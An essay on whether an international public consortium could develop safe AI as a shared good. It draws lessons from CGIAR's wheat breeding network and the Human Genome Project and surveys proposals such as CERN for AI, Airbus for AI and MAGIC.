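# Could an international public consortium build safe AI as a commons? Lessons from CGIAR and the Human Genome Project

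## Two public research consortia and the idea of AI as a commons

A research consortium is a lasting arrangement in which several funders and research bodies pursue a shared programme. Some people who work on AI policy have proposed that governments and foundations form one to develop safe AI and share the results with everyone. There are two precedents. Since 1971, governments, foundations and development agencies have funded international crop breeding through CGIAR and offered the seed to countries around the world. In the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, public agencies and a British charity sequenced human DNA and put the results online for anyone to use. Whether a consortium could fund and share safe AI in the same way depends first on what kind of economic good safe AI is.

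### Public goods and commons

One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public spending and gives national defence, street lighting and clean air as examples. A smartphone has neither property, so it is a private good. A streaming service is a "club good" because one more viewer takes nothing from the others, but the company can shut out people who do not pay. With fish in the sea, it is hard to keep boats away, but every catch leaves fewer fish for others. Both properties come in degrees. A public good counts as global when its benefits cross borders and generations and the group of people who benefit has no clear boundary.

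The usual problem with public goods is free riding, or benefiting from a shared good without helping to pay for it. A country that will get the result whether or not it contributes has a reason to let others pay.

A commons is a resource that a community shares under rules on who may use it, on what terms and who maintains it. People often use the word more loosely, for anything free to take. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the grass. Hardin concluded that commons were doomed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recounts how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that Hardin's pasture had no rules, whereas most real commons do. Ostrom studied irrigation systems,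 inshore fisheries, forests and alpine pastures, some of which had lasted for centuries. The durable ones tended to have a clear membership, rules that tied what people took to what they put in, a say for users in changing those rules, and monitors who answered to the users.

Drawing on Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, Garrido-Merchán argues that shared knowledge needs such rules even though it does not run out as grass does. Copying a dataset costs nothing, but storing it, documenting it, checking its quality and defending its licence all take time and money.

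A wheat variety shows the difference between free access and shared upkeep. A farmer can multiply a handful of seed and pass it on, so once a variety is released it behaves much like a public good. But it stays useful only if somebody stores pure seed, records its ancestry, and breeds a replacement when a new strain of disease overcomes its resistance. Giving seed away doesn't fund that work, so a commons also needs a way to pay for it.

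An AI model is like seed up to a point. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. Copying it costs almost nothing, but someone still has to document it, correct its faults, test it for new kinds of misuse and eventually train a successor. It also requires more of the recipient than seed does. Most farmers who receive seed already have land and know how to plant it, but a health ministry that downloads a large model may have neither the computers to run it nor the staff to adapt it. Stinckwich and colleagues argue that an open licence gives little real access where computing power, data and expertise are missing. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, certifies open technologies that serve development. Its registry held 241 entries at the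 beginning of 2026, but Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues that no AI system had yet received formal recognition.

A consortium does not necessarily produce a public good or a commons. If ten governments pooled their money, built a model and kept it to themselves, the model would be a club good.

### CGIAR

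CGIAR grew out of research institutes that the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had backed in the 1960s. The best known were the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico, whose new rice and wheat varieties had made headlines. Administrators at the two foundations and the World Bank wanted to repeat that work with other crops in other countries, so in May 1971 they brought donors together as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Lorek and Curry's *Past, Present, and Future Histories of CGIAR* describes the group as an ad hoc consortium of governments, aid offices, philanthropies, UN agencies and international financial institutions. The World Bank and two UN bodies sponsored it. A committee of scientific experts chose the problems to work on and tended to favour founding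 a new centre with a clear mandate, so the network grew from four centres in 1971 to thirteen in 1983 and eighteen a decade later. Generosity was only part of the motive. Lorek and Curry cite historians who link the early rice and wheat work to the Cold War, when Western governments hoped that better harvests would calm rural unrest in Asia and Latin America.

CGIAR's website lists thirteen centres, though others count fifteen, probably because some have merged. The centres breed crops and also study livestock, fish, water and food policy. Eleven genebanks hold their collections of germplasm, the seed and other living plant material that breeders work from. The centres usually reach farmers with the help of national programmes, each country's own public crop research service, which test, adapt and release varieties at home. Milach and Sundstrom (2026), in *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio*,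 count more than 2,700 partners of all kinds in over 160 countries. CGIAR (2025) reported revenue of $1,050 million for 2024, up from $902 million the year before. That is less than one percent of what the world spends on agricultural research, according to Fowler and Coffey (2026), in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*. Fowler and Coffey, who both run organisations that campaign for the centres, argue for public money because the centres work on the crops and problems of poor smallholders, in which companies invest too little, and make the results openly available.

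### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the complete set of genetic instructions in human DNA, about three billion chemical letters. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy paid for much of it. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, funded the Sanger Centre, one of the project's largest laboratories. The project's leaders wanted a reference sequence that any scientist could use without payment or permission. In 1996 they agreed, in what became known as the Bermuda Principles, that the public laboratories would post new sequence online within 24 hours. The project finished in 2003. Unlike CGIAR, it had a defined product and an end date, so its funders never had to decide whether to keep paying for improved versions for fifty years.

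The geneticist Craig Venter announced Celera, the private competitor, in 1998 because he thought the public effort was slow, expensive and distracted by arguments over things like who would get the credit. He planned to finish by 2001 with a faster and perhaps less accurate method. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, he meant to sell access to the data, file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes and seek full patents on a few hundred. Venter considered it wrong to give the sequence away, and he expected patents to preserve some control over who could access it. The funders' rules on release, rather than anything about the data itself, determined whether the sequence was intended as a public good or a club good.

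### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. To make one, a developer starts with a network whose parameters are close to random and trains it on enormous quantities of text, code and images. For text, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developer then trains the model on worked tasks and graded answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems.

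All this requires data, compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) and skilled people. Garrido-Merchán describes training collections that draw on the writing and images of much of humanity, and clusters of specialised chips that only a handful of firms and states can obtain. In late 2026 the leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies train the strongest open-weight models. Because these are private firms, a public consortium for AI would be closer to the position of the genome project after 1998 than to that of the crop centres, which chose work that companies had mostly left alone.

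The inputs to AI safety research are also harder to share than its output. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that compute, research money and specialist talent are both rival and excludable, while the knowledge that safety research produces is often neither. A chip training one developer's model cannot train another's at the same time. A consortium that gave away everything it learned would still have to outbid companies for chips and engineers.

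A safe AI model should be reliable, doing what its makers and users intend in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. It should resist misuse, giving no help to a person planning a cyberattack or a weapon. It should also stay under human direction, accepting correction and shutdown and pursuing only goals that the people responsible for it have approved. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a reliable model might carry out a criminal's instructions. Safety research is the work of building such properties into AI systems and testing for them.

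### Is AI safety a global public good?

A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers, so Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little. The same problem arises between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dollar spent on better methods for testing AI systems brings 20 cents of benefit to each of ten countries. The dollar produces two dollars of benefit worldwide, but the country that spends it gets back only 20 cents, so on its own it spends nothing. If all ten countries reason this way, nobody develops the methods. If all ten agree to pay a dollar each, every one of them receives two dollars' worth of benefit. This is the economic case for a consortium, and it applies to AI testing methods as it does to wheat research.

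One exception is when a country cares enough about the result to pay for it alone, and everyone else benefits anyway. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might play this role in AI safety, for instance by setting standards mainly for their own benefit. But they add that powers acting separately could also drive each other into a race.

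Several international groups have used the term "public good" in discussing AI, but they apply it to different things. Scientists at a 2024 meeting in Venice, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, applied it to technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, focused mainly on scientific understanding of AI. A UN advisory body also included institutions and infrastructure. The difference matters because the case is far stronger for some of these than for others.

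The main doubt is about how separate efforts combine. Suppose three developers take care at levels of 9, 8 and 2 out of 10. Some public goods depend on the total effort, which here is 19. Others depend only on the best effort, here 9, as with a scientific discovery that everyone can then use. Others depend only on the worst effort, here 2. Blomquist and colleagues find all of these patterns within AI safety. A new way of verifying that a system behaves as intended is a best-effort good. Protection from accidents is much closer to a weakest-link good, like disease control, because an unsafe system built in one place can do harm everywhere. Raising the most careful developer from 9 to 10 adds to shared knowledge but leaves the least careful developer at 2.

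A consortium is well suited to producing knowledge, but it cannot directly make developers use it. Sharing good methods makes it easier to be careful, and some careless developers are presumably careless because they lack the means. Others are in a hurry, and tests still take weeks to run even when the method is free. Crop breeding faced less of this problem because a country that declined a better wheat variety mostly hurt its own harvest, although crop diseases do cross borders.

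The weakest-link picture can be overstated. The damage a careless developer can do depends on how capable its systems are, and few organisations can build the most capable ones, so the gravest dangers may come from only a few links. That is a reason to hold those few directly responsible. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global good could blur this responsibility by making safety everybody's job. The number of links also grows each time powerful weights become free to download, since anyone who can run and modify the model becomes one.

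Another difficulty is that safety knowledge can't always be separated from knowledge of how to make AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues regard tools for detecting harmful content, test protocols, procedures for handling incidents and shutdown mechanisms as fairly easy to separate. It is harder to separate research on giving models the right aims and research on reliability, since a more reliable system is usually more useful too. If a consortium published all its reliability research, it would strengthen the systems of careful and careless developers alike.

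## What the proposed public AI consortia would build

Proposals for an international public body in AI have multiplied since 2023, and they differ most in what the body would make. Some would have it produce safety research that any developer could use. Others would have it train a trustworthy model and open it to everyone. The most ambitious would move development of the most capable models into one international project, and some of these would also ban the same work elsewhere.

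The proposed products differ because their advocates worry about different problems. Advocates of shared research think nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe. Advocates of an open model mostly fear that a few companies will own a technology everyone depends on. Those who want a single project fear that competition between developers will make all of them less careful about safety.

### Shared safety research and tests

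In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, described four international bodies that the world might come to need. One of these, the AI Safety Project, would carry out shared research. It would need compute, engineers and leading experts, and would get models to study through agreements with the companies that had built them. Ho and colleagues expected governments already worried about AI, such as those of the United States and Britain, to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups. More countries would join later, so that developers around the world would recognise the research and use it.

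The project would develop ways to detect dangerous abilities in a system, training methods that reduce harmful behaviour, and procedures for running a system safely, such as monitoring it and responding to accidents. It would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Ho and colleagues suggested that member states could instead jointly own inventions with commercial value, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. Reliability research has both safety and commercial value, so somebody would have to decide case by case what to publish and what to keep for members.

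The bigger obstacle is getting access to the models. A researcher with deep access could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to refuse, and a leak could also spread a dangerous system. Ho and colleagues proposed giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers who test a model, or attack it to find faults, can often use an API, which lets them send the model questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, requires the weights themselves, but those of an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

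Interpretability research has become easier to do outside AI companies since 2023, because researchers can now download strong open-weight models without asking permission. But the project would still need the companies' permission to study dangers that first appear in their newest private systems.

Ho and colleagues also worried that a prestigious public project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see and influence how systems are built. They suggested joint appointments as a remedy, but left open whether such a project was the best way to make AI safer.

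Governments already pay for parts of this. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have run joint tests of AI models and compared their methods. The network has no laboratory of its own, and each government funds its own institute. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its institute in 2023. The British institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The Alignment Project is a consortium, but it pays researchers where they already work, whereas Ho and colleagues had in mind a large institution with its own computers and engineers.

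The proposed consortia were modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. CGIAR looks like a closer match. Its centres produce breeding lines that national programmes test and adapt, much as a safety project would produce methods that developers fit to their own systems. Neither kind of work has a natural end, because old tests can fail on new models just as resistant wheat can succumb to new strains of disease. But a safety project would have to borrow its most important research material from the companies whose work it was checking, while the crop centres hold their own germplasm.

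### A trustworthy model open to all

Some advocates of public AI think testing is far too modest an aim. The data scientist Martin Goodson told the European Commission in October 2023 that Britain's plans for an AI safety institute were like reducing the Human Genome Project to checking Celera's data for errors. *An AI for humanity* (Goodson, 2023) argued that technology companies had absorbed the knowledge of the world's experts without permission and were now selling access to it. Goodson wanted an international, publicly funded project to build an open model that would outperform the commercial ones, much as the genome project had put human DNA beyond any company's control.

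Goodson's talk was a call to action and did not specify most of the design, including the budget, the host and the licence. He also presented the public sequencing effort as a response to Celera, although it had begun eight years before the company existed. Safety in Ho and colleagues' sense was not his main concern, and he called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, a "science fiction smokescreen" created by large technology companies. His model would be trustworthy because the public would own it.

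In a 2024 essay for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Lilian Coral drew a different lesson from the Human Genome Project. Goodson saw a rescue from a would-be monopolist, but Coral described Celera's work as a complementary industry programme and the whole effort as a successful collaboration. She wanted the US Congress to fund a consortium and a government department to house it. Universities, national laboratories and companies would work with like-minded institutions in rich and poor countries to build and maintain an open language model that civic organisations could use. Coral also proposed an international meeting like the one that produced the Bermuda Principles, to agree on how developers should release new language models, keep them open and limit their harm. Both she and Goodson admired the genome project's practice of spending about five percent of its budget on ethical,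 legal and social questions.

Coral conceded that the comparison has limits. AI has no neat endpoint like a finished genome, and much of the technology is already in use. A reference sequence stays useful for decades, whereas a language model can fall behind within months. A rule of daily release would also achieve much less for AI, because a half-trained model is of little use to anyone, while a biologist could use a stretch of DNA sequence on the day a laboratory posted it. An open public model would resemble the genome project in its purpose, as a free alternative to a private product, but its upkeep would be more like that of a crop variety.

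The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a much more specific design, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. The natural founders would be the EU, its neighbours in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would pay most of the initial cost, an estimated €30–35 billion over three years, with some money from companies. The institution would work in four areas: basic research on how AI systems function and how to make them reliable, training large models, applications such as cybersecurity and power grid management, and hardware. At least a quarter of staff spending and compute would go to basic research, because the Centre expected that quick applications would otherwise crowd it out.

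Work would follow two tracks. In one, programme directors with wide freedom would each coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe, on the model of ARPA, the US defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Each director would first spend three months refining and defending a plan. In the other track, teams would work together inside the institution, often under tight security, on large models or on research that an attacker could misuse. Programmes would normally last five to seven years.

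Access to the models would become more restricted as they became more capable. At first the institution would publish them for anyone to download. Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for help funding its programmes. If models became more dangerous still, it would keep the weights and answer users' queries itself. Full member countries could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and have access to less sensitive research and to products run from the institution's own computers.

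The Centre for Future Generations thus proposed an open model only while openness seemed safe. The plan starts close to the Bermuda Principles but could end with a club good, with the models shared less widely as they became more useful. The genome project never faced that choice, because nobody thought a longer stretch of DNA sequence was more dangerous to publish than a short one.

Another group of proposals is inspired by Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, built up to compete with American manufacturers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that research consortia are the wrong tool for making a model people will use. It argues that a competitor to the leading companies needs one product strategy, while a typical European consortium has twenty research agendas competing for a fixed pot of money. It also criticizes governments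 for having paid for scattered models that go unused.

Their alternative is a Public AI Company that would combine existing efforts in countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Each country would contribute a company, a public laboratory or a partnership of the two. Together they would carry out pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. Each national body would then adapt the shared base model to its own language, culture and data, and own and run the result. Tan and colleagues wanted to begin with about four laboratories. Because good open models already existed, they suggested building demand for those before training a frontier model. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* said its team was still incubating the plan with partners.

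Sharing pre-training would avoid much duplicated work. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan estimate that participating laboratories could move up to 70 percent of their pre-training money into adapting models and getting them to users. The base models would be open source and free to use, so outsiders could build on them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, also recommends pooled pre-training for what it calls bridge powers, countries outside the American and Chinese lead. It identifies reliable AI as a market for these countries, because industries where mistakes have serious consequences need confidence in a system before they use it.

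Switzerland's Apertus is a small-scale example of a public model. The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, develops it in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The initiative releases the training data, code and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can check how the model was made and, with enough compute, reproduce it. Most companies that offer open-weight models withhold at least some of this. The training data covers more than 1,000 languages. Version 1.5, released in 2026, accepts other inputs besides text, handles longer documents and follows instructions better. The initiative also released 16 smaller models in June 2026, and an adapted version of Apertus handles in-house translation in Ticino.

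Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its ability to compete. The downloads suggest that Tan and colleagues were too quick to dismiss public models as unused, though they don't measure regular use. Taylor and Tan describe how public computing centres and cloud companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled computers to answer Apertus users' queries free of charge. In a related paper, *AI Multilateralism*, they treat this as a first working example of AI infrastructure that countries could own together, and sketch a 36-month path for a small coalition to extend it.

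When Goodson spoke, he could name Meta's Llama 2 and the Emirati model Falcon as promising open models that still trailed OpenAI's best. As of late 2026, companies, mainly Chinese ones, give away models far stronger than any that existed then. Offering a free model is therefore no longer enough to justify a public consortium. It would also have to provide what those companies leave out, such as training data that outsiders can inspect, support for neglected languages, or an assurance that the next version will also be open.

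Many potential users also lack the means to run free models. Ho and colleagues discussed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could buy access from existing developers on behalf of poorer countries, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines. The collaborative might not need to train a model. But Ho and colleagues doubted that access would help much without education, infrastructure and local businesses to put the technology to use, and they were unsure whether the money would do more good in other kinds of development aid.

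### A single project for the most capable models

Neither shared research nor an open model would stop a private company from building something dangerous. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most economically valuable work.

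The ban would apply to any training run above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> (a million billion billion) arithmetic operations. Most outside estimates suggest that OpenAI had already exceeded this with GPT-4. Members would require cloud computing companies to block larger runs, and would later track advanced chips and restrict their export to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue as before.

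Selected researchers would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth. They would start with models about as capable as others at the time and try to build versions with provable limits on their behaviour, moving on to stronger models only if that worked. The models would stay inside the facility. Signatories would at first receive the scientific results, perhaps new medicines, after checks that these posed no danger. Later they might share the profits from more general systems. All signatories would benefit, but few would take part in the most sensitive research.

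Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence for the safer kinds of AI they hoped to build, and that one central institution might be slower to find them than many independent groups. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the ban. Their precedent was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had workable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would ban the existing technology before looking for a substitute.

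In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a gentler way to a similar end. A small coalition of companies and countries would grow steadily and pool its civilian AI work. Its members would first build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could steal a model from them. Next they would combine their safety research, test one another's systems and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. They would build systems well beyond human intelligence together only after that, and would finally spread the benefits around the world.

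Brundage wants the coalition to secure its best ideas before pooling them, because otherwise they could be stolen. He doesn't propose a general ban on work outside the project. He expects the project to get so far ahead that it could slow down when a safety problem arose without rivals catching up, even if they cut corners.

Brundage also gives more detail than most on who could use the results. People everywhere might have limited remote access to the strongest system and freer access to weaker versions, including "distilled" models, which are smaller and trained to imitate the large one. The project could place some of these in secure data centres abroad and release others openly. He leaves open which results would be free and which the participating companies could sell. This is a large gap in a plan for sharing, since those companies would have to give up some of their most valuable secrets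 to take part.

Ownership is much clearer in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a draft treaty. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important to the supply of advanced chips, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest money in return for shares, and the United States would hold a majority. Other countries and companies could buy in later.

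The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models. If technically possible, it would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that no single country could take them. Members would need the project's approval to train any model outside it with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the limit proposed for MAGIC. They would also have to accept checks that such a model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself.

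Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and could buy access to models the project chose to offer. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. The note's author considers the plan tentatively desirable and feasible, but warns that it could concentrate power and that many of the details are surely wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a more gradual route. A US-led partnership with allies and companies would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining projects.

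CGIAR and the Human Genome Project offer little guidance on a monopoly of this kind, because both left rivals free to work. Seed companies went on breeding and selling their own varieties, and Celera could sequence the same DNA as the public laboratories. Their records can still help with smaller questions, such as how to divide work among many countries. A single AI project also might not create a commons. Forethought's version, with its shareholders, profits and contractors, would be closer to a company that governments own together.

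### Why so many plans share the name "CERN for AI"

Supporters of all these products have invoked CERN, each for a different feature. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. Ho and colleagues cite it as an example of scientists from many countries working together on a hard problem. The Centre for Future Generations uses the name for a public institution that would restore Europe's strength in a technology where it has fallen behind. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN controls access to the Large Hadron Collider, its giant particle accelerator, because nobody else has one. But CERN got that position by building a very expensive machine. No treaty barred other countries from building their own, and the United States ran a large collider near Chicago until 2011.

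Brundage noted that the name "CERN for AI" leaves open, among other things, the project's goals, members and legal form, and whether it would replace private development or exist alongside it. He wondered whether to keep using the term. It has since been used more broadly. After OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, Koukoulopoulos (2026) used it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* to call for scientists to organise a joint response to AI's growing role in research.

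The European Commission has also used the name "CERN for AI", which annoyed some of the researchers who had campaigned for such a body. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea. The Commission later used similar language for its AI Gigafactories, which are large computing centres, and for its programme on AI in science. In a February 2026 article, Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accused the Commission of playing with words. They drew on a report that CAIRNE had published two months earlier, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

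Hoos and Irgens base their argument on six features that they believe made CERN work. An international treaty gives it political standing. It takes only public money and does not answer to any company, single country or body such as the Commission. Each member state sends a scientist and a political representative to its governing council. Its funding is large and stable enough for projects that last decades. It brings people and equipment together in one place. Scientists from across Europe spend time there and take what they have learned home. Hoos and Irgens find no such model in the Commission's initiatives, and describe the science programme as largely a bundle of calls for grant applications.

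The complaint seems fair. Computing centres provide computing power for research, but they are not a shared programme with its own staff and aims. The best-known part of the science programme is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to pool computing power, data, funding and expertise for scientists who develop or use AI. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about a third of one percent of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for three years. RAISE may well help scientists, but it is not designed to build a frontier model, and AI safety is not its main purpose.

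The Centre's own "CERN for AI" would also fail Hoos and Irgens's standard, though, because it would accept money from companies, spread much of its work across Europe and do without a new treaty. The Centre commissioned a legal comparison and favoured a Joint Undertaking, an existing EU form for partnerships between public bodies and companies, because a treaty could take years to negotiate. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, used that form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. Which side is right depends on what the consortium is meant to produce. A consortium that wants to compete with the leading models can hardly spend years on a treaty, but safety research will need steady money for decades, so a slow start may be acceptable.

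## How CGIAR's shared breeding reached farmers, and what it returned

CGIAR's centres relied on national programmes to get new varieties to farmers, as a safety consortium would rely on AI developers to use its methods. The wheat network is the oldest of the centres' breeding networks and arguably the most successful. Byerlee and Dubin described how it worked in *Crop Improvement in the CGIAR as a Global Success Story* (2009). Both had spent decades with the network, Dubin as deputy director of the wheat programme at CIMMYT, so they knew it in detail but were hardly neutral.

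### From a cross in Mexico to a farmer's field

A new wheat variety begins with a cross, in which a breeder fertilises one plant with pollen from another to combine their useful traits. In the 1990s CIMMYT's breeders in Mexico made about 8,000 crosses a year. The offspring of a cross differ from one another, so breeders keep the best plants from each of several generations until they have a line whose seed reliably produces similar plants.

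Norman Borlaug, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's wheat work in Mexico from the 1940s, sped up wheat breeding by growing two generations a year, one in the central highlands and the other in the irrigated valleys of Sonora, in the north-west. This "shuttle breeding" halved the time it took to produce a variety, to five or six years. It also made the wheat more adaptable, because plants had to do well in two very different places to be selected. Over time the Mexican wheats stopped depending on a particular day length to flower, so they could grow at many latitudes.

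Traditional tall wheat tends to topple over when farmers fertilise it heavily. In the 1950s Borlaug's team bred genes from a short Japanese wheat called Norin 10 into its own wheat. The resulting "semi-dwarf" plants had short, stiff stalks and put more of their energy into grain. They yielded at least 40 percent more than older varieties, and the gap widened with more fertiliser.

CIMMYT sent its most promising lines abroad in nurseries, standard sets of seed that scientists in many countries planted and compared. A strong national programme might ask for early material that still varied a lot, and a weaker one for lines nearly ready for farmers. From the 1980s CIMMYT also designed nurseries for particular growing conditions, such as dry land or acid soil. Between 1994 and 2000 it sent 1.2 million samples to over 100 countries, or more than 11 tons of seed a year.

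The scientists who received a nursery planted it at their own programme's expense. They recorded each line's yield, height, flowering date, grain quality and resistance to as many as 15 diseases and insects, and sent the data back to Mexico. CIMMYT analysed the results, shared them with everyone in the network and used them to choose parents for the next crosses. A full cycle, from multiplying the seed to receiving the final results, took four years. Only about half of the nurseries produced usable data, but those covered far more climates and diseases than CIMMYT's breeders could have found in Mexico, and helped them pick out lines that withstood problems nobody had set out to test for.

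Each national programme then selected the lines that did best in its own fields. Small programmes often released one of these lines directly as a new variety, while larger ones tended to cross them with their own wheat. Of the spring bread wheat varieties that developing countries released between 1991 and 1997, 53 percent came from a CIMMYT cross and another 29 percent had a CIMMYT parent.

Public seed companies usually multiplied the seed, but farmers passed much of it to one another. In Pakistan in the 1980s, about half of farmers got their first seed of a new variety from other farmers. Half of Pakistan's farmers had adopted the high-yielding wheats within six years of their arrival. By 2002, varieties from direct CIMMYT crosses covered 33 percent of the developing world's spring wheat area, and varieties that national breeders had developed from CIMMYT parents covered another 36 percent.

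### Training and local names

CIMMYT never released varieties itself. Each country released them under names it chose, so closely related lines from one cross became Siete Cerros in Mexico, Mexipak in Pakistan and Kalyansona in India. Byerlee and Dubin believe this gave countries a sense of ownership and helped CIMMYT be seen as an honest broker. A minister could present the new wheat as a national achievement, and national breeders had no reason to see the centre as a competitor.

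Training did even more to hold the network together. Young scientists came to Mexico for about six months and spent much of that time working in the fields, often in hard conditions. More than 1,360 people from 90 countries had taken these courses by the time Byerlee and Dubin wrote. They learned to run trials and take notes in the same way, which made results from different countries comparable. They also became friends, and Byerlee and Dubin report that this kept information moving even when governments were on bad terms. CIMMYT also posted senior scientists abroad to work alongside national breeders, and organised travelling seminars that took scientists from several countries to experiment stations and farms.

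The training helped when the semi-dwarf wheats reached South Asia in the mid-1960s, because scientists who had returned from Mexico were there to test them. India's wheat production rose by 121 percent between 1966 and 1971, and Pakistan's by 65 percent. People soon called the spread of high-yielding rice and wheat the Green Revolution.

Nobody has measured how much of this success came from training and local naming. Byerlee and Dubin base their argument on long experience, and the countries that sent the most trainees may already have been the most interested in wheat research. It is still plausible that both helped, because the system relied on hundreds of scientists doing careful work that CIMMYT didn't pay for.

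The rice centre also served partly as an exchange through which countries got each other's best breeding material. About 70 percent of the entries in the international rice nurseries came from national programmes, and over a third of the rice varieties that countries released had a parent from a third country.

### Measuring the returns

Economists usually express the value of this research as a benefit-cost ratio. A ratio of 10:1 means that each dollar spent produced ten dollars in benefits, with later benefits counted for less than earlier ones. Byerlee and Dubin cite a 2005 study that put the ratio for international wheat breeding between 50:1 and 390:1, depending on the assumptions.

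The range is so wide partly because credit is hard to divide. Suppose CIMMYT makes a cross and a breeder in Pakistan selects and improves a line from it. The variety would not exist without both of them, so each could claim all of the benefit, and any division between them is a convention. In an earlier study, Byerlee and a colleague estimated that wheat research in developing countries produced about $3 billion a year in benefits, and credited half of this to the international network. CIMMYT's wheat budget was under $20 million a year, which suggests a benefit-cost ratio of roughly 75:1. But that calculation overstates the return, because CIMMYT's budget left out the land and labour that national programmes put into the network.

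Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020) found a much lower figure in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*. They collected all the estimates they could find of the returns to CGIAR research and to public agricultural research in low- and middle-income countries, and converted most of them to a common measure. The median was about 10:1 for both kinds of research. They warn against concluding from this that donors could fund national programmes alone, because many of the studies measured work that centres and national programmes had done together.

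Alston and colleagues also checked whether a few successes could have paid for everything else. Nine projects, on wheat, rice, potatoes, sweet potatoes, beans and cassava, had produced benefits of about $1,783 billion. They credited CGIAR with only a quarter of this and assumed that every other project had achieved nothing. The benefits were still 7.5 times the cost of all of CGIAR's work from 1960 to 2010, which was about $60 billion.

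Alston and colleagues acknowledge that these figures have weaknesses. Most of the underlying studies concern crop breeding, whose results are relatively easy to measure, so the estimates are little guide to the returns on CGIAR's work on forests or food policy. Evaluators may also have preferred to study projects that had gone well. The SoAR Foundation, which funded the study, campaigns for agricultural research. Still, the investment would have lost money only if the true benefits were less than a tenth of the estimate.

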